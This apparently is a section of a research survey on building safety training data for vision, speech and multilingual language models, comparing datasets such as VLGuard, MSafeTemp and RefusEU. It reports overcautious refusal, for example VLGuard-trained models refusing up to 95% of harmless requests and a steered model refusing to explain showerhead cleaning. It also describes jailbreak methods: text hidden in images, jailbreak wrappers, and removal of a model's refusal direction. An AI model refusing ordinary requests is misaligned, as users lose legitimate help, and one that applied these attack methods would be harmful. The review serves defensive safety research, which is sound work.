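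Generated images avoid some of the privacy and licensing problems, but commercial generators may block the prompts. Wu and colleagues used only models with public weights, because proprietary ones may refuse to create or edit safety-sensitive images. They don't report how often this happens. Models with public weights seem to be a workable substitute, since Hu and colleagues generated many of their images with one, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Commercial models don't refuse all such work. Zong and colleagues had GPT-4 write requests about harmful images, but they stopped at 2,000 training images because of GPT-4's price.

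### The main training sets

| Training set | Year | Size | Contents of each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 2024 | About 3,000 pairs on 2,000 images | Image, request, one answer |
| SPA-VL | 2024 | 100,788 | Image, question, preferred and rejected answer |
| RMS | 2025 | 35,610 | Image, text, safe and unsafe answer |
| ContraSafe-VL | 2026 | 53,101, including 10,115 contrasting pairs | Image, question, preferred and rejected answer |

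Zong and colleagues built VLGuard from existing collections of hateful memes, private photographs, dangerous objects and problematic advertisements. For each of 977 harmful images, GPT-4 wrote one request and an answer explaining the problem. For each of 1,023 harmless images, it wrote a safe and a harmful request, with answers to both. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 general examples. The model's response rate fell from 72.6% to 0.2% on requests with harmful images, and from 87.5% to 0.9% on harmful requests about harmless images. The test was easy because its images came from the same collections as the training images.

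VLGuard training can also make models refuse too much. LLaVA answered 91.2% of harmless questions that sound dangerous before VLGuard training, 80.8% after training with the 5,000 general examples, and 41.6% after training without them. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) repeated the mixed training on another model, InternVL2-8B, which became overcautious and less helpful. LLaVA stayed helpful, which the paper attributes to the general examples having come from LLaVA's own training data. In a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, VLGuard training raised refusals of harmless requests from 21.0% to 95.0%, according to another group's results cited in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

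Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) automated the whole construction of *SPA-VL*, which is more than thirty times as large and covers 53 subcategories of harm. But models can learn less about images from it than its size suggests. Wu and colleagues had a model rate the safety of SPA-VL's requests from 1 to 5, with 3 or less counting as unsafe. The average was 2.8 for the words alone and 3.0 with the image, so most of the harm was already in the words.

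Qu and colleagues began with images instead of a list of harms. They gave 10,000 everyday photographs to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and asked it to name behavior that would be risky in each scene but harmless elsewhere. For example, a text about heating becomes risky when paired with a photograph of a bookstore, because paper burns. This produced 39 kinds of risky situation. The researchers then searched a much larger image collection for similar scenes, generated a text for each and had another model filter the results. All 500 examples they checked by hand met their criteria.

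They used this set, RMS, to train a guard model, so their results don't show whether training on it makes an assistant safer. The guard model judged 26% of VLGuard's test examples correctly, compared with 15% for one trained on the same amount of VLGuard's own data. On another test, MSSBench, the RMS model did worse than both models it was compared with. The guard models in this comparison were unreliable whichever data they were trained on, and none got more than 37% right on any test.

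### Contrasting pairs

ContraSafe-VL scales up the idea of pairing one question with two images. Wu and colleagues had a model write questions that are safe as text but unsafe with a particular image. An image-editing model then changed the image until the same question became safe. For other questions, they started with a safe image and added the risk. Without edits in both directions, a model could learn that edited images are always safe. Three models voted on the safety of each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if exactly one version was judged unsafe.

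Alongside the DPO loss, Wu and colleagues use a second one, which compares two images for the same answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log r_m - \log r_{m'})\big), \qquad r_m = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid m, q)}{p_0(y \mid m, q)}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $m$ the image that the answer fits and $m'$ the other image. The ratio $r_{m'}$ is $r_m$ with $m'$ in place of $m$, and the remaining symbols have the same meaning as in DPO. The loss falls when the answer becomes more likely with its own image than with the other one. The model thus learns to associate a warning about drugs with the syringes and a training plan with the rowing machine.

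Wu and colleagues fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion weights each. Averaged over eight safety tests, the share of harmless answers rose from 71.5% to 96.9% in Qwen2-VL, from 80.8% to 96.9% in InternVL3.5 and from 92.0% to 96.4% in Qwen3-VL. Average scores on three general tests changed by less than a point.

ContraSafe-VL's lead over other data sets is much smaller than these gains. The researchers first trained every model on 20,000 ContraSafe-VL examples, then continued with either ContraSafe-VL or one of four rival sets. The best rival for each model ended 0.8 to 1.4 points behind, which is a small gap when a single judge does the scoring. Better evidence for the contrasting pairs is that Qwen2-VL balanced safety and over-refusal less well when the researchers removed them.

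The high safety scores also depend on what counts as safe. Before any safety training, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 80.1% on VLSBench in Wu and colleagues' study but only 13.8% in Hu and colleagues' study. Hu and colleagues count an answer as safe only if it refuses or warns the user, while Wu and colleagues count any answer that their guard model classifies as harmless, which could include a vague answer that misses the danger.

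### Speech and video

Safety data for speech is easy to make when the harm is in the words, because text-to-speech software can read existing written requests aloud. *SARSteer* (2025) describes pairs of harmful and harmless spoken requests made this way, with 100 pairs for alignment and the rest for testing. *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) reports fine-tuning audio models on harmful questions matched with refusals and harmless questions matched with helpful answers.

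The larger spoken sets are for testing. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) uses spoken versions of two text sets, with 520 and 939 prompts. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) turns 520 requests into 8,320 recordings by voicing each request neutrally and in five emotions at three intensities. The combinations multiply here too, but software can produce the extra recordings cheaply.

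Reading text aloud doesn't produce examples in which the harm depends on the sound. A user might play a recording of a stranger and ask who is speaking, or someone who sounds like a child might ask for something suitable only for adults. Such examples need recordings or voices chosen for the purpose, and real voices raise the same privacy problem as real photographs.

None of the training sets described here contains video, though others may. Video is probably harder to cover with safety data than still images, because the harm can depend on the order of events.

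### How far text-only safety training carries over to images

There is far more safety data for text than for images. This shortage would hardly matter if safety training on text alone also protected a model against harmful images.

Two studies from 2024 reached opposite conclusions about text-only safety data. Zong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on a text-only safety set instead of VLGuard, with the same 5,000 general examples. The model stopped complying with plain harmful text requests, but the share of requests with harmful images that it responded to fell only from 72.6% to 56.6%. Its compliance with FigStep, an attack that writes the harmful request inside an image, fell from 90.4% to 87.0%.

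Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, used a different method, unlearning, which directly makes harmful answers less likely. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{refuse}} + \ell_{\text{keep}}$$

The first term, $\ell_{\text{harm}}$, is the usual loss on a harmful answer. Its minus sign means that training raises this loss, so the harmful answer becomes less likely. The second term is the loss on a refusal of the same request. The third measures how far the model's answers to normal requests have drifted from the original model's answers.

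The researchers applied unlearning to LLaVA-1.5-7B using only text, then tested the model on two attacks that use images. Attack success fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on Jailbreak in Pieces and from 37.5% to 1.8% on a subset of JailBreakV. Unlearning with FigStep's images took more than six times as long and worked much less well, leaving attack success at 28.5% and 21.0%. But FigStep is small, and supervised fine-tuning on a more varied image set brought the rates down to 7.9% and 6.8%. Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that the range of harms in the training data matters more than whether it includes images.

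Hu and colleagues then argued that a model could refuse the unsafe requests in many image tests without looking at the picture. They examined four common tests, including JailBreakV, and found that fewer than 1% of the examples were unsafe only because of the image. In nearly all the unsafe examples, the text revealed the harm. To remove this shortcut, they built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-text pairs whose questions are harmless as text. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on VLSBench before training and after supervised fine-tuning on either text or images with text.

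| Model | Before training | Text only | Images with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7 | 14.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8 | 67.4 | 78.4 |

Training with images worked better in all three models, so image data adds something that text lacks. But text-only training produced about half of the improvement in the smaller LLaVA model and more than four fifths in the newer Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL apparently applied much of what it learned from text to images. It may also just have started refusing more requests of all kinds. VLSBench can't test this because it contains no harmless requests.

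The objection doesn't discredit all the evidence for unlearning. Jailbreak in Pieces, which combines altered images with harmless text, was not among the four tests that Hu and colleagues examined. But they also found that textual unlearning made LLaVA-1.5-7B repeat itself and score zero on two tests of general ability. Chakraborty and colleagues had reported no loss in answering questions about images.

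Balaji, Ren and colleagues repeated the unlearning experiment on LLaVA-1.5 and two other older models in *One Modality to Forget Them All* (July 2026). After text-only unlearning, attack success on FigStep was below 5% in all three, so the protection carried over. They then made 90 new images with harmful writing in a wider range of styles. The models failed to refuse 58–69% of these, and the guard model Llama Guard marked 16–39% of the answers as unsafe. The true rate of harmful answers may lie between the two measures, because some answers without a refusal were gibberish and Llama Guard missed 74% of the answers from unlearned models that human raters considered unsafe.

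The protection from text-only unlearning is therefore shallow, even for harmful words inside an image. Balaji and colleagues didn't test text-only unlearning on harmless questions that become dangerous when paired with a picture, so their study doesn't settle the disagreement over VLSBench. They also didn't compare text and image training on the same harms with the same number of examples, which would show what the images add.

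Guard models offer some further support for transfer. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes guard models for Southeast Asia that were trained only on text and did best in six of seven settings with images. The models they were compared with had no safety training on images either, so the result shows that text training can help a guard model with images, but not that it can replace image training.

Even where text-only training is enough, developers need image data to check the result. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports on models that misbehaved after fine-tuning on a narrow set of images. A judge gave them an average misalignment score of 71 on questions with images and 41 on text questions. A developer who tested those models with text alone would have missed much of the damage.

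## Generating the missing safety data

When training examples are scarce, developers often have a language model write more of them. This is harder for safety than for most subjects because the examples include harmful requests. A well-aligned model often refuses to translate such a request, paraphrase it or adapt it to another country, even if the result would help make another model safer.

Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, translated their data with Google Translate partly because, unlike language models, it doesn't refuse harmful text. They also had to leave GPT-4o out of a comparison because its filters blocked the test prompts. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, found that Llama-3.1-70B wrote harmful requests more readily in English than in languages such as Polish, where such requests are scarcer.

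One solution is to use a generator that doesn't refuse, or to hide the harm from the generator. Neuwinger and colleagues used the second approach to build MSafeTemp, a multilingual data set released in October 2026.

### How the MSafeTemp pipeline works

Removing a few words often makes a harmful request harmless. Neuwinger and colleagues have a model remove those words, translate the rest, and then insert new words. The table shows these steps for a mild, invented request. In the real pipeline, the last three rows would be in German.

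| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| English seed | How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing? |
| Template | How can I SECRET_ACTION without TARGET_PERSON noticing? |
| German template | Wie kann ich SECRET_ACTION, ohne dass TARGET_PERSON es merkt? |
| Harmful variant | How can I copy my neighbour's house key without him noticing? |
| Harmless variant | How can I plan a surprise party without my sister noticing? |
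| Local variant | How can I get my flatmate's Schufa report without her noticing? |

Schufa is Germany's main credit bureau, so a translation of an English request would be unlikely to mention it.

Google's Gemma 4 31B finds the shortest phrases that make a seed request harmful and replaces them with labelled slots. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B then checks that the resulting template makes sense and that the rest of the request is unchanged. Gemma translates the text around the slots, and GPT-OSS-120B checks the translation. Gemma corrects any mistakes by rewriting only the faulty words, in up to three rounds. It also writes two paraphrases, so each seed has three templates per language.

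Gemma then fills each template five times with harmful content, producing up to 15 variants per seed and language. It writes the whole sentence each time because pasting a word into a slot would produce bad grammar in languages such as Zulu or Polish, where words change form with their role in the sentence.

The harmless variants keep the wording of the harmful ones but ask for something ordinary. The researchers use them to test for over-refusal and to train the model on requests it should answer. For some variants, a full answer would still reveal something dangerous. The researchers exclude these borderline requests from the over-refusal test and train the model to answer them helpfully while withholding the dangerous part.

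For the local variants, Gemma wrote a "cultural card" for each language, listing local groups, organizations, events and institutions. Gemini Flash 3.6 checked the cards, and the researchers reviewed only the cards in a few languages they knew. For each template, a judge decided whether anything on the card fit. It rejected, for example, entries of the wrong type and entries that would swap victim and perpetrator.

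A final judge checks every finished variant. In an earlier version of the pipeline, the judge sometimes described a variant as harmful in its reasoning and then gave the opposite verdict, which caused most of the early rejections. The researchers now ask it a separate yes-or-no question for each criterion and combine the answers with ordinary code.

### What the pipeline produced

For training, Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,500 harmful English requests from WildGuardMix, a public collection, into about 1.84 million prompts in 44 languages. They set aside 500 of the original requests, with all their variants, for testing. They also built a second test set of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages from 200 requests in HarmBench, another public collection.

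Almost all of the templates passed the checks, but in the WildGuardMix part, the judge later accepted only 52% of the harmless candidates. Most of the rejected candidates were still unsafe. Only 28% of the templates had a slot that something on the cultural card could fill, so the finished set contains 97,120 local variants, about 5% of the total.

People with experience in AI safety or content moderation checked a sample of the prompts, making 600 judgments in 11 languages, each in a language they spoke natively or fluently. They rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They judged 19% of the "harmless" labels wrong and were unsure about or skipped the rest. Some thought a request was still harmful when it was framed as fiction or softened in some other way.

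The check is small, with one or two raters per language, and the results vary a lot. Raters endorsed 79 of 80 labels in German but only 22 of 40 in Greek, where they also rated naturalness at just 3.38. The check covers ten European languages and Chinese, so it provides no evidence about the quality of the Yoruba, Amharic or Bengali prompts.

### The language gap in open models

Neuwinger and colleagues used the HarmBench prompts to test open models with 8 to 70 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The English variants went through the same pipeline as the others except for translation, so they are a fairer comparison than the 200 original requests.

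| Model | English originals | English variants | Translated | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 11.9 |

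Olmo looks perfectly safe on the English originals but answers about one in seven translated requests unsafely. Qwen has almost no gap between English and other languages. Llama is less safe in English than in other languages, also on the WildGuardMix test. Weaker safety outside English is therefore not inevitable for open models. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the 70-billion-weight Apertus has a larger gap than the 8-billion-weight version.

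Attack success varies widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Apertus-v1.5 averages 1.9% on translated requests but reaches 15.5% in Yoruba and 11.1% in Hausa. Olmo's attack success is 2.4% in French, 24.4% in Greek and 21.9% in Hungarian. Surprisingly, it is only 7.8% in Amharic, which has far less digital text than Greek. Olmo may write Amharic too poorly to give a harmful answer.

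A model with a low attack success rate on plain requests can also be vulnerable to jailbreaks. The researchers put the local requests inside jailbreak wrappers, ready-made texts designed to trick a model into complying. The attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 24.6% for Apertus-v1.5 but stayed below 0.1% for Qwen.

Neuwinger and colleagues argue that local requests reveal different failures from generic ones, which would justify writing cultural cards even though local entities made most of the models safer. In one German example, the smaller Olmo-3-7B refused all five generic variants, which asked it to call on football fans to harass a referee, but complied when asked to call on a real extremist movement to harass naturalized citizens. In two other models, about 45% of the failures that occurred with only one type of filler, generic or local, occurred with the local one.

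That figure doesn't prove that culture is the reason. In the HarmBench test, at least 83% of each model's unsafe answers came from templates where some fillers worked and others failed. Two batches of generic fillers might therefore also produce different failures.

### Training on the generated data

To test how well the data works for training, Neuwinger and colleagues had Gemma write refusals and helpful answers and GPT-OSS-120B check them. They mixed these responses with general instruction data and trained four released models of seven or eight billion weights, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. Each cell gives three percentages, for the released model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after DPO.

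| Model | Attack success, HarmBench | Refusal of matched harmless requests | Refusal on OR-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 4.6 → 35.7 → 24.8 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 52.5 → 26.4 → 49.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 82.6 → 27.4 → 34.6 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
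| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 83.2 → 45.6 → 38.4 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced attack success in the three models with a lot of room to improve. The gains were nearly as large in the 16 test languages absent from the training data. This is good news for languages without safety data, but it also means that training may not have needed as many as 44 languages.

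DPO mainly reduced over-refusal on the matched harmless requests, as expected when the helpful answer is preferred in most training pairs. Both Apertus models ended with lower refusal rates than they started with, but Olmo's rate stayed well above its starting point. The improvement didn't always extend to other harmless requests. On OR-Bench, DPO made Olmo and Apertus-8B refuse more often, and Olmo's refusal rate went from 26.4% back up to 49.8%, although some of those refusals may be justified.

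None of the four models recovered much of its lost mathematics performance. Another run supports the group's suspicion that the general instruction data caused part of the loss. When the researchers gave the base version of Apertus-8B the same supervised training, its score fell from 49.9 to 45.2, while the released version's fell from 63.3 to 50.3. Because the two versions ended with similar scores, the training seems to have undone much of what the released model had gained in its own post-training. Better general data might reduce the loss, but these runs didn't test that.

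The HarmBench gains may also make the training look more effective than it is, because those prompts come from the same pipeline as the training data, though from different seeds. On the handwritten Aya Red-teaming requests, Llama was already at 0.8% before training and ended at 0.5%. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, its toxicity score worsened from 4.4 to 6.1. The data clearly teaches models to refuse requests like those in MSafeTemp, but the evidence that it makes an already safe model safer in other ways is much weaker.

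### CultureGuard and translation that keeps the harm

Joshi and colleagues built the CultureGuard data set with generators that don't refuse. They started from an English collection of requests and answers labelled safe or unsafe, and a model picked out the examples tied to a particular culture. Mixtral-8x22B, an open model chosen partly because it doesn't refuse this work, rewrote those examples for each target culture. For example, it turned a request for jokes about one ethnic group into one about a group better known in India. It wrote in English because open models are weaker in other languages. Google Translate then translated everything into eight languages. With the English originals and some generated jailbreaks, the set has 386,661 examples in nine languages.

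To catch changes in whether a text is harmful, Joshi and colleagues translated each text back into English and kept it only if

$$g(x) = g(B(T(x)))$$

Here $x$ is the English text, $T$ translates it, $B$ translates it back, and $g$ is the safe or unsafe label from an English guard model. The filter needs few resources because it doesn't require a guard model for Thai or Hindi. However, it can miss a translation error that the back-translation reverses. If $T$ turned the drug slang "weed" into the German word for a garden weed, $B$ could turn that back into "weed", and the label would stay the same. The filter can also discard a good translation because of a back-translation error.

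A second filter, a model that grades fluency and accuracy, might catch the "weed" error, but Joshi and colleagues set its threshold low to avoid losing many examples. Lemofouet and colleagues describe another approach by Ge and others (2025), who designed a translation framework to preserve toxicity and demonstrated it on Singlish text that mixes languages.

Lemofouet and colleagues also write that native speakers validated CultureGuard's data, but the original paper doesn't support this. Joshi and colleagues report a manual check of a small sample and describe their method as needing no human input. They relied on models for the rest. GPT-4o rated the cultural adaptations 3.74 out of 5, and they noticed that Mixtral sometimes returned a text unchanged or changed it only superficially.

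They trained a guard model on the data and measured it with an F1 score, which is high only if the guard catches most harmful texts and raises few false alarms. An earlier guard trained on the English collection averaged 64.2 across several multilingual tests. Adding plain translations raised this to 81.7, and cultural adaptation raised it to 82.8. The final version, with generated jailbreaks and stricter filtering, reached 84.2. Most of the gain came from adding data in other languages. The number of languages mattered little beyond four, since in a separate comparison on requests in 17 languages, guards trained on two, four and nine languages scored 79.1, 84.3 and 85.0.

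None of this shows whether CultureGuard would make an assistant safer.

### RefusEU and the case for more languages

RefusEU, a data set for AI assistants by Krasnodębska and colleagues, contains over 4,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers in each of 12 European languages. Given a crime category, a specific activity and a writing style, models wrote the requests directly in each language instead of translating them from English. The group generated more than 100,000 requests per language and kept only those that two guard models both classified as unsafe.

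Llama-3.1-70B generated the preferred answers under instructions to refuse. The rejected answers came from a third-party version of the same model, whose refusal direction had been removed to stop it from refusing. In a manual audit of 1,200 examples, every preferred answer was a valid refusal.

The group then used DPO to train two models whose refusals had been largely disabled in the same way. The table shows average attack success across the 12 languages.

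| Training data | Pairs | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| English | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English data alone is not enough, and their results for the larger model, with 70B parameters, support this. After English-only training, attacks on it still succeeded 19.8% of the time in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on all twelve languages. However, the 70B model's improvement could come partly from having more examples. For the smaller model, English alone worked slightly better on average than all twelve languages, with a twelfth of the data.

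The starting models may make English data look more effective than it would be with other models. Both had learned to refuse before the alteration, so the English pairs may have restored an old behavior instead of teaching a new one. All the languages are European and have far more digital text than Twi or Igbo, so the results are weak evidence about whether English data would be enough for those two languages.

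### Copying refusals from a stronger model

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is an obvious way to get safe answers for languages where nobody has written any. MSafeTemp and RefusEU both use it in part, since larger models wrote their refusals.

The method can backfire. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhang and others (2026) trained open multilingual models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. Resistance to jailbreaks improved in both high-resource and low-resource languages, but only with filtered data. Without filtering, the success rate of jailbreaks rose by up to 16.6 points. The explanation given is that ambiguous refusals from o1-mini confused the student model. Such a refusal might start with an apology and then explain in general terms how the harmful thing works, so a student that copies it learns to give both. Filtering out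 the ambiguous refusals reduced the damage.

A refusal from a safer model is therefore not automatically a good training example. MSafeTemp and RefusEU both include checks on the safe answers. The borderline requests in MSafeTemp probably need the most care, because their answers are meant to help with one part of the request and withhold another, and a student model may have difficulty distinguishing such answers from ambiguous refusals.

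### Models judging models

Models write most of this data, check it and then grade the models trained on it, so a shared blind spot could go unnoticed at every step. Neuwinger and colleagues used different model families for writing and judging, which helps. But GPT-OSS-20B, one of the safest models in their test, belongs to the same family as the judge that graded it, and the researchers advise caution about its score. They also tested Gemma 4 on prompts it had written.

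A guard model's score can depend on whose labels count as correct. On requests from PolyGuardPrompts, a guard trained on that project's data scored 84.7 and CultureGuard's guard scored 79.3. On answers in CultureGuard's own test set, CultureGuard's guard scored 85.5 and the other scored 80.4. CultureGuard's lead on four outside test sets is stronger evidence that its guard is better, though the lead was only 1.3 points on handwritten requests from Aya Red-teaming.

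The weak point of MSafeTemp is its "harmless" label. In a human check, raters rejected 19% of these labels. If the raters are right, some of the training data teaches models to answer requests they should refuse, but the check is too small to estimate how much.

### Many variants of few seeds

MSafeTemp has about 740 prompts for every WildGuardMix seed, so its 1.84 million prompts do not represent 1.84 million different harms. Nearly all the seeds are adversarial, often long role-play scenarios, and over a quarter concern sexual content. Gemma also introduced some repetition. In languages whose scripts have capital letters, 20 first names, most often Elena, make up 16% of the names in the role-play prompts.

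The variants still add variety. Harmful slots received over 2.8 million distinct entries, and no entry made up more than 1% of any language's total. The variants also make testing more thorough. Apertus-70B gave an unsafe answer on 12.3% of HarmBench templates when the researchers tried one filler per template, and on 29.9% when they tried all the fillers. The evidence that the variants help training is less direct. After supervised fine-tuning, the attack success rate against Llama on variants of the 500 unseen WildGuardMix seeds fell from 10.5% to 0.7%, so what it learned extended beyond the training seeds. A run with the same seeds and far fewer variants would show whether the number of variants helped.

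### Labels inherited from English

Every MSafeTemp variant keeps the harm category of its English seed, even if a local entity changes what the request is about. In one seed, the user asks the model to play a recruiter who rejects women over 35. The Swiss German local version replaces the women with asylum seekers, whom the recruiter accuses of "welfare tourism". Both are about discrimination in hiring, but the second also draws on a current political dispute and may be more inflammatory. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that local variants can be more severe than their labels indicate.

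Slots can add local people and institutions, but not a kind of harm missing from the seeds, such as the toxic local products in the Hausa example. CultureGuard has the same limitation, and Joshi and colleagues say their fixed list of categories may miss culture-specific harms. Generation can therefore produce more examples of harms that native speakers and safety researchers have already thought of, but someone who knows the place still has to supply the harms that English collections lack.

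### Publishing harmful prompts

Neuwinger and colleagues released all of MSafeTemp, including the harmful prompts and jailbreak wrappers, under a permissive license. Users only have to accept a content warning. The wrappers work well against some open models. When each request was tried with ten wrappers, at least one wrapper got harmful content out of Llama-3.1-8B for 60% of requests, compared with 4% for Qwen3.5-9B.

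The added danger is probably modest. The seeds were already public, the wrappers come from a public Microsoft tool, and MSafeTemp pairs its harmful prompts with refusals. RefusEU carries more risk because DPO needs rejected answers, and those in RefusEU are harmful by design. But anyone can produce similar answers with the altered Llama model, which is also public.

Publication has a cost for measurement too, because the HarmBench variants can now end up in other developers' training data.

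## How few safety examples are enough

MSafeTemp has 1.84 million prompts, but some methods train on a few hundred safety examples or fewer. The idea goes back at least to 2023, when Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues reported in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that adding a few hundred safety examples to the general instruction data for Meta's Llama models made the models much safer. Developers also add small amounts of safety data during later task training so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Recent methods need even fewer examples, or only requests without written answers. Nearly all of them start from a model that already refuses most harmful requests in English.

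### A steered copy as the teacher

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) trained four released models on 100 harmful English requests without written answers. Each model learned from a teacher that was a modified copy of itself.

To make the teacher, the researchers run the model on 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests and compare the hidden states. This gives a refusal direction $d$, much like the one that Oppong and colleagues calculated. They then add $d$ to the hidden state $h$ at one layer, for every token:

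$$h^{*} = h + d$$

This technique, activation steering, changes no weights. The steered copy refuses almost everything. When asked for an easy way to clean a showerhead, one copy replied that cleaning it was not safe. Such a copy would be useless as an assistant, but attack success against the four steered copies averaged less than 0.1%. Telling the models in a system prompt to be safe left the average between 0.7% and 4.5%.

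The researchers next identify the words that make up a refusal. They have the steered copy refuse the 160 harmless requests and look at the first five to seven tokens of each refusal. At each position, they list the 200 tokens whose probability the steering raised most. The 50 tokens that appear most often on these lists become the safety tokens. The first token of each refusal gives openings such as "I" and "Sorry", and the later ones add words that explain the refusal, such as "illegal" and "harmful".

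In training, the original model, now the student, writes eight answers to each of the 100 harmful requests. At each position in an answer, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{v \in S} p_s(v)\,\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

Here $S$ is the set of 50 safety tokens, and $p_s(v)$ and $p_t(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token $v$. If the sum covered the whole vocabulary, training would pull every token's probability towards the teacher's, including those of tokens needed for mathematics and code. When the researchers tried this on Llama-3.2-3B, its average score in mathematics and coding fell from 45.6 to 41.1, but only to 44.9 when they restricted the sum to the safety tokens. For Qwen3-4B, this restriction made almost no difference.

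The table shows average attack success on seven safety tests and the average score on five general tests.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | General score before | General score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 | 0.9 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 | 1.5 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 4.1 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 3.5 | 63.6 | 63.2 |

SafeSteer cut attack success by about two thirds in the Qwen models but hardly changed it in Llama-3-8B. A rival method reduced attack success in Llama-3-8B to 2.5%, with about the same general score, after training on the full data set from which the 100 requests came. More data may therefore still help some models, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

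SafeSteer doesn't always preserve general ability. The general scores in the table come from models that always choose the most likely next token. When Li and colleagues let the models choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, SafeSteer lowered Llama-3.2-3B's general score from 60.1 to 55.6.

The choice of safety tokens also matters, because training on the wrong ones can do serious damage even with only 100 requests. In one run, the researchers chose the tokens from the original model's answers instead of the steered copy's refusals. Most of the chosen tokens were line breaks, and after training, attack success against Llama-3-8B on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

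### Translated reasoning and filtered translations

STAR-1 is a set of about 1,000 safety examples for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The examples teach a model to reason from a safety policy to a refusal. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* (Al Sahili, 2026) tested whether the reasoning should also be in the user's language. The experiment used a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion weights that reasons in the language of the request. GPT-4o mini translated the examples, and a Llama 3 model judged the results. The table shows the percentage of safe answers on two tests, averaged over English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi.

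| Training data | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 57.0 |
| Original English STAR-1 | 66.0 | 75.4 |
| Translated requests, English reasoning | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Translated requests and reasoning | 82.6 | 84.2 |

The English examples alone helped a lot on average. Translating the requests added another 8 to 15 points, but translating the reasoning added only 1 or 2, which is too small a gain to rely on when the test used one small model and one automatic judge. Al Sahili gives this result more weight, partly because the model trained on translated reasoning often did better in English than the one trained only on English. One suggested explanation is that the model is trained on the same safety reasoning in many wordings. The multilingual sets may also have contained several times as many examples, so the extra gain could come from more training rather than more languages.

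Small sets can work for guard models too. Lemofouet and colleagues describe ConsistentGuard, which outperformed larger classifiers after training on only 1,000 samples.

The earlier Hindi result, in which 40,000 filtered examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones, is weaker evidence about safety than it first appears. In *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-405B to translate general English training data, leaving code, formulas and web links unchanged. A second model rated each translation from 1 to 5 for fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and the researchers kept only those that scored 5 on every criterion. Another filter checked that each answer still fitted its request. About half of the 200,000 examples remained after both filters.

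Paul and colleagues then trained a Hindi model on these examples and compared the results on Hindi tests of conversation, instruction following and mathematics. Only about 5% of the data concerned unsafe content, and those tests don't measure refusal. The model also trained on 200,000 English examples, so the comparison was between 240,000 and 400,000 examples in total. The study supports filtering translations but doesn't show how many safety examples a Hindi model needs.

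### Using English behavior in place of new answers

For a low-resource language, good answers are often harder to get than requests. Some researchers therefore change the loss so that the model's behavior in English guides its training in other languages.

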